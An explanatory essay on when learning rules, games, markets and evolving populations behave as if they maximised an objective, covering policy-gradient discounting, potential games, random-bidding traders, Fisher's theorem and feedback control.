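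Let θ be the list of weights and θ* the fixed point. The average push is −B(θ − θ*), where B is a table of numbers that is not symmetric in general. Averaging B with its mirror image Bᵀ gives a symmetric table A, and the function

f(θ) = (θ − θ*)ᵀ A (θ − θ*)

has its minimum at θ*. What is left over, B − A, only ever pushes at right angles to the line between θ and θ*. So the push towards the fixed point is exactly as strong as it would be under gradient descent on f, at half the gradient's length. Liu and Olshevsky call B(θ − θ*) a splitting of the gradient, and describe it as having the same angle to the fixed point as the true gradient. Strictly, the part of the push along that line is what matches, since a sideways push can change the angle.

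A cork in a draining bath moves in much the same way. The water carries it around the plughole as well as towards it, and the circling doesn't affect its approach.

In the three rooms, suppose the predictions for B and C are correct and the prediction for A is 3 too high. The average push on A's prediction is −1, but the push on C's is +0.9, because C's update uses A's prediction. After a tenth of a step, the errors for A, B and C are 2.9, 0 and 0.09. C's prediction has got worse, but the sum of the squared errors has fallen from 9 to about 8.42. Under this rule, errors move backwards round the circuit and shrink as they go.

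Even when the rule is guaranteed to converge, its predictions at the fixed point are generally not the best that the weights allow. With a neural network, whose predictions aren't simple weighted sums, the rule can diverge.

### The policy gradient and its missing discount

Policy gradient methods do choose actions. The policy picks each action with a probability that depends on adjustable numbers, again called θ. After the program finishes an attempt at a task, the rule adjusts θ to make each action the program took more likely, in proportion to the discounted reward that followed that action.

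For this to be the gradient of the expected discounted return, meaning the discounted total of reward over the whole attempt, the rule must discount a second time. The correct formula is

∇J = E[ Σ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here E is the average over attempts, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in state sₜ, and Q is the expected discounted reward from that action onwards. Q discounts future rewards back to step t, and the outer factor γᵗ discounts them from there back to the start.

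Most software leaves out the outer factor. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2020; revised October 2026) checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all eight omitted it. Only one of the eight papers that introduced these algorithms pointed this out. Omitting the factor helps with long tasks. With γ at 0.99, including it would cut the adjustment for the 500th step to less than 1% of its size, and the program would learn hardly anything from the later part of the task. The discount inside Q is worth keeping because it makes the estimates less noisy.

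Nota and Thomas show that what remains need not be the gradient of anything. Their example has two states with two actions in each. In the first state, one action leads to the second state and the other ends the task. In the second, one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and both end the task. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the better action in each state. Each depends on its own adjustable number through the S-shaped function σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and σ' is the slope of that function. The shortcut pushes the two numbers by

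F₁ = γ p₂ σ'(θ₁) and F₂ = p₁ σ'(θ₂).

F₁ contains γ because the reward comes one step after the first choice. The true gradient would have γ in F₂ as well. Because F₂ lacks this factor, the effect of θ₁ on F₂ exceeds the effect of θ₂ on F₁ by (1 − γ)σ'(θ₁)σ'(θ₂), which is positive whenever γ is below 1.

Moving p₁ and p₂ around a square loop between 0.2 and 0.8, with γ = 0.5, shows the same thing. The gain on each side of the square is the push times the change in θ. Because σ' is the rate at which p changes with θ, this gain equals γp₂ times the change in p₁ on the sides where p₁ moves, and p₁ times the change in p₂ on the sides where p₂ moves.

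| Side of the square | Gain with the shortcut | Gain with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ rises, p₂ stays at 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| p₂ rises, p₁ stays at 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| p₁ falls, p₂ stays at 0.8 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| p₂ falls, p₁ stays at 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Whole loop | 0.18 | 0 |

So the shortcut fails the strict test. But a short calculation that goes beyond Nota and Thomas's paper shows how mild the failure is. The gradient of p₁^γ · p₂ has the components γp₁^(γ−1)p₂σ'(θ₁) and p₁^γ σ'(θ₂). Multiplying both by p₁^(1−γ) gives F₁ and F₂ exactly:

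F = p₁^(1−γ) ∇(p₁^γ · p₂)

The shortcut therefore always points in the direction in which p₁^γ · p₂ increases fastest, and only the length of its steps is wrong. It passes a looser test that depends only on direction, like the one Ville's axiom applies to shoppers. It also raises both p₁ and p₂ at every step, so the undiscounted return, p₁p₂, always increases.

Two adjustable numbers make the looser test easy to pass, just as two goods do. With three, the shortcut can fail that as well. Suppose the first choice leads to one of two rooms, each with an action that earns 1 and an action that earns nothing. Let p₁ be the probability of going to the first room, and p₂ and p₃ the probabilities of the rewarded action in the two rooms. For small changes, the gain is γ(p₂ − p₃) times the change in p₁, plus p₁ times the change in p₂, plus (1 − p₁) times the change in p₃. With γ = 0.5, the program could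 go round this loop in straight lines:

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Gain on the way to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.040 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.005, back to the first row |

Every part of the loop goes with the push, so the shortcut isn't even a gradient with the wrong step length. On its own, though, the rule would never travel round this loop, because small steps always increase the undiscounted return, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)p₃. They do so because each push has the same sign as the corresponding part of that return's gradient.

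### A gradient that leads to the worst policy

Nota and Thomas's second example has a much worse outcome. A single number θ sets the probability p of action 1 in every state. At the first choice, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. At the second choice, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to a reward of −100. Always taking action 1 earns 99 in total, and always taking action 2 earns −99.

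With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The first choice contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The total, −2p(1 − p), is always negative, so p falls towards 0. The return from the first reward alone approaches −1 and the undiscounted return approaches −99, which are their lowest possible values. If the outer discount were restored, the second choice would have no weight and p would rise.

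Yet this update passes the strict test. It is exactly the gradient of −2p, because p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). Any smooth update to a single number is the gradient of some function. Passing the test is no guide to whether a rule increases the reward it responds to, because this update passes and still makes the return as bad as it can be. Failing is no guide either, since the two-state rule always improves the return.

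The example relies on extreme short-sightedness. If γ were above 0.01, the later reward of 100 would carry enough weight for p to rise. Nota and Thomas point out that longer tasks can produce similar failures at ordinary values of γ such as 0.99, and that programs that use the same numbers in many states, as neural networks do, are vulnerable to these failures. But their result covers only the plain rule, and several of the eight algorithms add other features. They also acknowledge that methods without the outer factor have worked well in practice, for reasons that nobody fully understands.

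Part of the reason may be that the discount factor is usually close to 1. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, shows that the shortcut equals the gradient of the undiscounted return minus an error whose size is at most proportional to 1 − γ. In the two-state example, the error is (1 − γ)p₂σ'(θ₁), all of it in the first component. If developers gradually shrink the step size and raise γ to 1, so that 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size, the rule has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return. Like any gradient method, it may still stop at a point that is only locally good.

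### Lyapunov functions

The squared distance in the three rooms falls at every moment, although the rule doesn't follow its gradient. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. In the basic case, it is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system takes, even if that path isn't the steepest way down. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) explains that such a function lets one prove, without solving the equations of motion, that a system settles down. Lyapunov functions are also useful for learning rules, whose updates are noisy. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (Karmakar, 2020) sets out how, if a suitable function falls along the path given by the average update, the noisy updates also end up where the function is zero, under standard conditions.

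A system's Lyapunov function is not necessarily its objective, because having one often shows only that the system settles down. A cup of tea has one, the squared difference between its temperature and the room's. Kellett surveys theorems which prove that, for broad classes of systems, a resting point that reliably draws the system back after small disturbances always has a Lyapunov function. For a linear system of this kind, where the velocity is a fixed matrix M times the position x, we can find one by choosing any symmetric, positive definite matrix Q (one for which xᵀQx is positive unless x is zero) and solving MᵀP + PM = −Q for P. The Lyapunov function is then xᵀPx.

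Lyapunov functions are also closely related to gradients. The steepest way down is the direction that loses the most height for the distance covered, so it depends on how distance is measured. Bárta and colleagues proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* (2012) that whenever a smooth function falls along every path of a system, some way of measuring distance makes the system's motion the steepest descent of that function, except at resting points.

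In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, the shortcut becomes exact gradient ascent on the undiscounted return p₁p₂ if one counts changes in θ₁ as about 1.4 times as long (in general, 1/√γ times). The same change of units works for the two-room example, where even the direction had failed the test. A test whose result depends on the units of an internal setting is a poor way to decide what counts as an optimiser. The shopper's test avoids this problem because anyone who measures apples by the dozen must also price them by the dozen, which preserves the symmetry.

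Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* shows that if paths spiral into a resting point, and both the motion near it and the Lyapunov function are smooth, then no smoothly varying measure of distance makes the system gradient descent at that point. Temporal-difference learning in the three rooms is an example. The differences between the errors shrink as they pass from room to room, so the predictions spiral into the fixed point. The learning has a Lyapunov function and reliably reaches the right predictions, but near them it is not gradient descent on any smooth function, however one measures distance.

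A more informative question is whether a rule raises a function named in advance, such as the undiscounted return. The two-state rule raises that return and the short-sighted rule doesn't, whatever the units.

### When a reward signal expresses a goal

Naming the return in advance is only useful if the return captures what someone wants. Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as preferences between histories, which are complete records of what a program observed and did, and between gambles over histories.

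The first four conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility:

- For any two gambles, the goal prefers one or is indifferent.
- Preferences don't run in circles.
- If A is better than B, a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions are enough to give every history a utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds, but calculating that might require remembering the whole history. For the reward to depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues require a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same first step to two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step, so it can weaken or erase the preference but never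 reverse it. They prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus a discount times the utility of the rest.

The discount in this theorem is part of the goal, but programmers often choose the discount factor γ to make learning steadier. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object more fundamentally to discounting when a task has no end and the program can't adjust its behaviour in each state separately. An optimisation problem needs a single number for each candidate solution, but discounted reward gives a policy one number for each state it might start from. If one policy does better from some states and another does better from others, the usual formulation gives no way to rank them. They recommend maximising the average reward per step instead.

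Some ordinary goals violate the five conditions. Suppose a firm wants the highest expected profit that keeps its average emissions at or below 1 unit. Plan A earns 5 and emits nothing. Plan B earns 10 but emits 2, which is over the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the firm carries out its chosen plan or shuts down, which earns and emits nothing. Choosing B would then earn 5 and emit 1 on average, which is within the limit, while choosing A would earn only 2.5. The firm now prefers B, and this reversal violates the third condition.

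A goal of doing different things in two successive states breaks the fifth condition, because the better second action depends on the first. A strong dislike of variation can break it too. Bowling and colleagues describe a program that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If variation in the total is bad enough, the program should choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. No reward based only on the latest step can express this goal if the program has no record of the first number. Including the first number in what the program observes solves the problem.

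## Markets, games and natural selection

The shoppers and programs described so far responded to prices or rewards that they could not affect. In a market, a game or an evolving population, how well one member does depends on what the others do. Each member may have an objective even if the group has none. A group can also look purposeful when its members have only minimal aims.

### Potential games

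Suppose ten drivers commute to the same town. A wide road always takes 10 minutes, and a narrow road takes 1 minute for each car on it. Drivers switch roads whenever this would save them time. If five cars are on the narrow road, a driver who joins them makes six, so her trip falls from 10 minutes to 6. Others follow until nine cars are on the narrow road. The last driver then gains nothing by switching, because her trip would take 10 minutes either way.

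Whenever a driver switches roads, a single function changes by the same amount as that driver's travel time. To calculate it, add 1 for the first car on the narrow road, 2 for the second, 3 for the third and so on, then add 10 for each car on the wide road. With five cars on each road, the total is 15 + 50 = 65. When one driver moves from the wide road to the narrow one, it becomes 21 + 40 = 61. The function falls by 4, which is the number of minutes the driver saves.

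Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley called games like this potential games in a 1996 paper. A potential game has a single function of everyone's choices, called the potential. When one player changes her choice and the others keep theirs, the potential changes by exactly the amount she gains. (The drivers want less travel time, so their potential is the function above with its sign reversed.) Every selfish switch raises the potential, and ten cars can be divided between two roads in only finitely many ways, so the drivers must eventually stop switching.

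The drivers therefore have an as-if objective as a group, although none of them has it in mind. That objective is a poor measure of how well they are doing, because they spend a total of 91 minutes travelling when they stop switching roads, compared with 75 when there are five cars on each road.

Many games have no potential. If two players choose numbers x and y and receive payoffs u₁ and u₂ that vary smoothly, a potential exists exactly when

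∂²u₁/∂x∂y = ∂²u₂/∂x∂y

at every point. In words, the second player's choice must affect the slope of the first player's payoff as much as the first player's choice affects the slope of the second's. With more players, this must hold for every pair. It is the whirlpool test again, applied to arrows that combine each player's push on her own number. When players choose from a list instead, one can let any two of them take turns to switch and then switch back. Over the four moves, the gains to whoever is moving must add up to zero.

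### Matching pennies

Matching pennies fails this test. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins $1 from the mismatcher if the coins match and loses $1 to the mismatcher if they differ. Suppose both show heads. The mismatcher gains $2 by switching to tails, because a $1 loss becomes a $1 win. The matcher then gains $2 by switching to tails as well. Next the mismatcher gains $2 by going back to heads, and then the matcher gains $2 by doing the same. Both players are showing heads again, but their gains add up to $8 instead of zero.

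The same thing happens if the players adjust their probabilities gradually. Let x be the amount by which the matcher's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for the mismatcher. On average the matcher wins 4xy and the mismatcher wins −4xy. If each follows the gradient of their own payoff, x changes at the rate 4y and y at the rate −4x. The point (x, y) therefore circles as in the earlier whirlpool, clockwise and four times as fast.

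Suppose the matcher starts by showing heads 80% of the time and the mismatcher 50%:

| Point in the lap | Matcher's chance of heads | Mismatcher's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 50% |
| One quarter | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 20% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 80% |
| Full lap | 80% | 50% |

The two players circle the point where both show heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, but they never get closer to it. Each player's winnings average zero over a lap. If the players move in steps instead of continuously, they drift away from the equilibrium. When both move by a twentieth of their slope at a time, the square of their distance from it grows by 4% with each step.

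Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, explain the circling by a conservation law. The quantity ½(x² + y²) stays constant, like the total energy of a frictionless pendulum. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) compares the players to a mass on a spring and extends the result to a large family of learning rules, in which players favour the actions with the best results so far. *Hamiltonian of polymatrix zero-sum games* (2025) uses the same law to explain why such learners can fail to reach equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

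Both players have a clear objective and act on it at every moment, but their joint behaviour doesn't steadily increase any quantity. A change of units turned some of the learning rules into gradient ascent, but it can't do that here because the path returns to its starting point.

The lack of a single objective matters in practice when developers train neural networks against each other. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Letcher and colleagues note that, without a single objective, there is no obvious way to measure progress, and neither network's score is a useful guide to image quality.

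Most games lie between the drivers' game and matching pennies. Letcher and colleagues split the table of cross-effects at each point into a symmetric part, like that of a potential game, and an antisymmetric part, like that of matching pennies. But *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that one can't, in general, write the players' pushes as the sum of a potential game and a purely circling one, so we can't assume that every group has an objective plus some circling.

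### Traders who bid at random

Members with clear objectives can thus form a group that has none. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) seemed to show the reverse, that traders without objectives can form a market that allocates goods efficiently. Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that named random prices.

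The idea came out of a course on program trading. Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that his students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A market with twelve copies of it did about as well as a market of students, and Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design, in which each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Buyers had a private value for each unit they could buy, and sellers had a private cost for each unit they could sell. They traded in a double auction, where buyers can raise the best bid and sellers can undercut the best offer at any time. When a bid and an offer crossed, the two traders traded one unit at the earlier of the two prices, and the market cancelled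 all other bids and offers.

Gode and Sunder tested two versions of a trading program that had no memory and did not learn. Both versions picked whole-number prices from 1 to 200. Unconstrained programs could name any price in that range, while constrained programs never bid above their value or asked for less than their cost. Students traded under the same five patterns of supply and demand.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total possible. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five units that buyers value at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and five that cost sellers 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome pairs 10 with 1, 8 with 3 and 6 with 5, for total gains of 15. If 10 is paired with 9, 8 with 7 and so on, no one trades at a loss, but total gains are only 5, an efficiency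 of 33%.

The students and the constrained programs both scored about 99%, while the unconstrained programs scored 90% or less. Even terrible trading can score well, however. In *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003), one pattern of supply and demand would give 88% if every available unit were traded, including those that cost more than they were worth. In another pattern, the lowest possible score was 56%.

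Tubaro explains why the constrained programs did so well. A buyer with a high value draws bids from a wider range, so its bids tend to be higher. Only the best bid and the best offer count at any moment, so the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first.

The no-loss rule also ensures that trading never reduces total gains. Each trade adds the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which is never negative because the price lies between the two. Trading can therefore raise total gains even though no trader knows the function that determines them.

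The market can fall short of the largest possible gain from trade. Gode and Sunder describe a seller with a cost of $7 and two buyers with values of $19 and $13. If the seller trades with the second buyer, the gain is $6 out of a possible $12. Allowing resale would fix this, because the second buyer could sell to the first. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011) reports a 1975 proof by Leonid Hurwicz and colleagues that, with unlimited resale, such traders end up where nobody can gain without someone else losing, provided that trades don't affect third parties. Even without resale, the losses may be modest. In Sunder's simple model, with one ideal trade and any number of inferior traders who might disrupt it, expected efficiency never falls below about 80%.

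### What the random traders leave out

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices converged towards equilibrium, the level at which supply equals demand. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, show that random traders' prices don't converge as people's do. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with programs that learned from past bids and offers which prices others were likely to accept. Random traders' prices swing less towards the end of a period, because the keenest buyers and sellers have already traded and left, but the wide swings return when the next period begins.

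Cliff and Bruten found in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can differ considerably from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are not mirror images of each other. Cliff explains in his lecture slides *Market-Based Systems* (2008) that the average depends on where random bids and offers overlap, and that this overlap is centred on the equilibrium price only if the two sides are symmetrical.

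The most important objection here concerns the no-loss rule, which Gode and Sunder presented as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that a market's organisers can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but have no reason to stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her. To do so, the organisers would have to ask her what the good is worth to her and confiscate her spare cash. Gode and Sunder (2003) observe that the same restriction can often be described either as a market rule or as a habit of the traders. The arithmetic is the same either way, but an auctioneer could enforce this rule only by knowing every trader's private values.

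The rule against trading at a loss belongs to the traders themselves. They can tell a gain from a loss and they refuse losses, so they are not quite without objectives. Becker's random shopper is different, because her budget limits her from outside. Tubaro concludes that the traders have more than zero intelligence, although they fall far short of maximising. The experiment still shows that traders in a market can realise nearly all the available gains when none of them looks for the best deal.

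The market's efficiency also depends on a rule that cancels all bids and offers after every trade, which lets the traders who made them draw new prices. LiCalzi and colleagues simulated markets of 200 constrained traders, 500 times with this rule and 500 times with every order staying in place. Average efficiency was 91.0% with the rule and 49.7% without it. The worst market with the rule (75.9%) was more efficient than the best one without it (68.4%). They also found that cancelling orders only some of the time can work about as well.

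The cancellations partly substitute for intelligence. A person whose bid is too low can reconsider and raise it, whereas a random trader can bid higher only if she gets another draw. Consistent with this, *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that learning greatly improves efficiency when orders stay in place but slightly reduces it when traders get new draws.

### Crowds of maximisers without a common objective

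The auction can be described as if it maximised total gains, because each unit is worth a fixed sum of money to each trader. In a whole economy, prices also affect how rich people are, so people's combined behaviour may not fit any utility function, even if each person is a perfect maximiser.

Suppose Ann buys only apples and owns an orchard that sells 60 apples a week and costs $40 a week to run. Ben buys only bananas and owns a plantation that sells 60 bananas a week, with the same running cost. In the first week, apples cost $2 and bananas $1, so Ann makes $80 and buys 40 apples, while Ben makes $20 and buys 20 bananas. In the second week, the prices swap, so Ann makes $20 and buys 20 apples, while Ben makes $80 and buys 40 bananas.

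Each of them is consistent, but together they bought 40 apples and 20 bananas, then 20 apples and 40 bananas, at the same prices that made these purchases contradictory for a single shopper. This happened because the price change moved money from someone who likes apples to someone who likes bananas. The economist Terence Gorman showed in 1953 that the problem disappears if everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way, since it then doesn't matter who has the money.

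Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s how little remains without such an assumption. Their results concern excess demand, the amount of each good that people want to buy minus the amount on offer, at every set of prices. If everyone maximises utility, excess demand has three properties under standard conditions:

- It changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change.
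- It stays the same if all prices double.
- Its total value, adding up all goods at their prices, is zero, because people can spend only what they earn by selling.

The theorem is that almost nothing else follows. For any function with these properties, and any range of prices that stays away from zero, some economy of utility maximisers with as many people as goods has exactly that excess demand throughout the range. Market demand can therefore rise with price, and it need not satisfy the Slutsky conditions. Tubaro mentions that Sunder combined this theorem with the success of the random traders to conclude that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly markets.

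Prices in such an economy can cycle, as the players' strategies do in matching pennies. In 1960 Herbert Scarf gave an example with three people. The first owns a unit of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and cheese, the second owns a unit of cheese and wants equal amounts of cheese and wine, and the third owns a unit of wine and wants equal amounts of wine and bread. The economy is in equilibrium when all three prices are equal. If each price changes in proportion to the excess demand for that good, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the prices both stay constant. For a given sum of squares, the product is largest when the prices are equal, so prices that start out unequal never become equal and keep cycling.

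### Whether a market that nobody can exploit has a utility function

Although Ann and Ben's purchases contradict each other, no series of changes can leave either of them worse off if they accept a change only when neither objects. Some people who work on AI safety assume that a system that can't be exploited in this way must act as if it had a utility function, but others have pointed to markets as a counterexample.

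Describing the outcomes more finely, as who owns what instead of how much there is in total, removes part of the trouble but doesn't produce a utility function. Suppose someone offers a change that costs Ann $1 and gives Ben $3. Ann refuses. If the change had already happened and someone offered to reverse it, Ben would refuse. The pair therefore keeps whichever outcome it has. A utility function could explain this only by giving the two outcomes the same score, but then adding a cent for each of them would make the pair accept the change. Ann would still refuse, because she would lose 99 cents. The pair neither prefers one outcome nor is indifferent, which violates the first condition that Bowling and colleagues place on goals.

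A pair like this can also miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose a second offer gives Ann $3 and costs Ben $1, and Ben refuses that one. Accepting both offers would have left each of them $2 better off.

The reply is that sensible people wouldn't turn this money down. Ben could accept the first offer and pay Ann $2 out of his $3, leaving each of them $1 better off. If they can always make such payments, they will accept any offer that increases their total money, and their total money is then a utility function for the pair. Even if side payments are impossible, they might agree in advance to accept whichever offer turns up. If the two offers are equally likely, each gains $1 on average.

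Both sides are partly right, because their claims are about different markets. A system that nobody can exploit need not have a utility function. For it to have one, its members must also pass up no joint gains, which depends on whether they can find each other, bargain and keep their promises. Two business partners often can, but thousands of strangers on an exchange usually can't. Ann, for example, will be tempted to break an advance agreement once she learns that the offer that came up is the one that costs her money. The members also have to agree on how to share the gains, which their separate utility functions don't determine.

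### Firms that survive without planning to

Selection, like bargaining, could make a market look like a maximiser, because firms that make losses eventually close, whatever their owners were trying to do. Armen Alchian built a theory on this in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that when the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, so the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine what a firm should do. In his account, the economy selects the firms that make a profit, whether through foresight, imitation or luck.

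In Armen Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads that they choose at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be moving a day later, because those on the other roads will have run out of petrol. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, so the traffic as a whole responds to an incentive even though no traveller has changed course.

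In his 1953 essay, Friedman used a similar argument to defend treating firms as profit maximisers. Alchian's version supports a weaker conclusion, because a firm only needs to cover its costs to survive, and that may not require the best possible policy if its rivals are no better. Selection also can't favour a policy that no firm has tried. Sidney Winter added in 1964 that firms must keep their methods for long enough and that the profitable ones must grow. Otherwise, this year's profits have little effect on which methods are common next year.

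### Fisher's theorem

Organisms pass on their methods more reliably than firms do, so biology is the best place to look for selection that maximises something. In a population where half the organisms leave 3 offspring each and the other half leave 1, average fitness, measured by number of offspring, is 2. If offspring are copies of their parents, three quarters of the next generation are of the first type, so average fitness rises to 2.5. The rise of 0.5 equals the variance in fitness (1) divided by the original average (2). As long as each type's fitness stays fixed, average fitness rises in every generation until only the fittest type is left.

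Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, looks like a general version of this. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness, which can't be negative. Biologists long read it as a claim that average fitness always rises, and then found many exceptions. In 1972 George Price argued that Fisher had meant something narrower. In Price's reading, the theorem covers only the change in fitness caused directly by selection altering gene frequencies, with each gene's average effect held constant. Everything else, including changes in those effects as the population changes, counts as a change in the environment. Read this way, the theorem holds very generally, but average fitness can still fall.

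Average fitness can fall under natural selection when an organism's success depends on what others do. Suppose organisms meet in pairs. Two helpers leave 3 offspring each and two cheats leave 1 each, but when a cheat meets a helper, the cheat leaves 5 and the helper none. Cheats do better whoever they meet, so selection always favours them. As they replace the helpers, the population's average falls from 3 offspring to 1.

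Selection can also cycle. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types with different throat colours. Orange males hold large territories and take females from blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak into orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males out. Each type spreads when the type it beats is common, and over several years each became the most successful in turn.

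In the simplest model of such a contest, each type gains 1 against the type it beats and loses 1 against the type that beats it. A type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Every gain is matched by a loss, so the average payoff stays at zero even as the shares change. The product of the three shares is also constant. Because that product is largest when the shares are equal, a population that starts with unequal shares never reaches equal ones, as with Scarf's prices. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits Ethan Akin and Viktor Losert with the similar result that, when two populations play a zero-sum game against each other, their combined distance from equilibrium, suitably measured, stays constant.

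### Organisms as maximisers

The biologist Alan Grafen accepts that average fitness can fall, but claims in his Formal Darwinism project that selection leads individual organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is roughly an organism's own offspring plus its effects on its relatives' offspring, weighted by how closely related they are. Grafen proves mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and a formal problem in which an organism picks the best of its available strategies. For example, if every organism already has the best strategy, selection is not expected to change the frequency of any gene, and no available alternative would spread.

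The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016), that neither these links nor Fisher's theorem establishes a general principle of maximisation. The links describe what would be true of a population at the optimum, but don't show that populations reach it. Sickle-cell disease shows how a population can fall short. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none, but people with two copies become seriously ill. When both parents have one copy, a quarter of their children, on average, inherit two. The gene's frequency can therefore settle at a level where many people don't have the best combination. Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under certain conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

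In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent whose goal is fitness from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses the best traits. He is more sceptical of treating selection as an agent. Selection can turn a population of helpers into cheats, which is hard to describe as a wise choice. Treating an organism as an agent can be useful, he argues, but only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved to contribute to a single overall goal.

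Grafen's claim and Birch's objection are partly compatible. If a biologist finds that a bird lays about the number of eggs that maximises its surviving young, that is good evidence that the as-if description fits that trait, whatever is true of selection in general. It doesn't show that the bird wants many young, or that the description fits its other traits.

A single body can also lack unity of purpose. Male mice that carry one copy of a set of genes called the t haplotype may pass it on to 90% or more of their offspring, instead of the usual half. This lets it spread even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. This biased inheritance harms the mouse's other genes, so the mouse, a little like Ann and Ben, has parts that do well under different outcomes, and no single ranking of outcomes serves them all.

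## Feedback and movement towards a target state

A mouse keeps its body at about 37 degrees in warm weather and cold, and warms up again after a chill, even if there are conflicts among its genes. Engineers and philosophers have often counted a system as goal-directed if, like the mouse, it reaches the same end from many starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. On this view, the system needs an end that it tends towards, but not a ranking of every outcome.

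### Negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, applied this idea to machines and animals. They counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the system has a definite relation to another object or event. Their example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo that steers towards its target. A clock has a purpose for its owner but isn't purposeful in this sense, because its hands don't move towards a final condition.

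The torpedo works by negative feedback, meaning the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next in a way that shrinks the gap. The thermostat, which Rosenblueth and colleagues don't mention, later became the standard example. The heater's warmth closes the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature, which makes the thermostat switch the heater off.

Feedback can also carry a system away from its goal. Suppose a heating and cooling system checks a room's temperature once an hour, and the room is 4 degrees too cold. If the system corrects half the error each time, the error shrinks to 2 degrees, then 1, then a half. If it corrects two and a half times the error, the room becomes 6 degrees too warm, then 9 too cold, then 13.5 too warm. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared swings like these to a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain.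 When patients with this damage bring a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel made the idea more precise by requiring goal-directed behaviour to be both plastic and persistent. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to keep it from the goal. For example, a mammal's blood stays at about 90% water. If the animal drinks a lot, its kidneys remove water from the blood faster, and if it sweats, its muscles release water into the blood. Bedau sets out and criticises Nagel's account in *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

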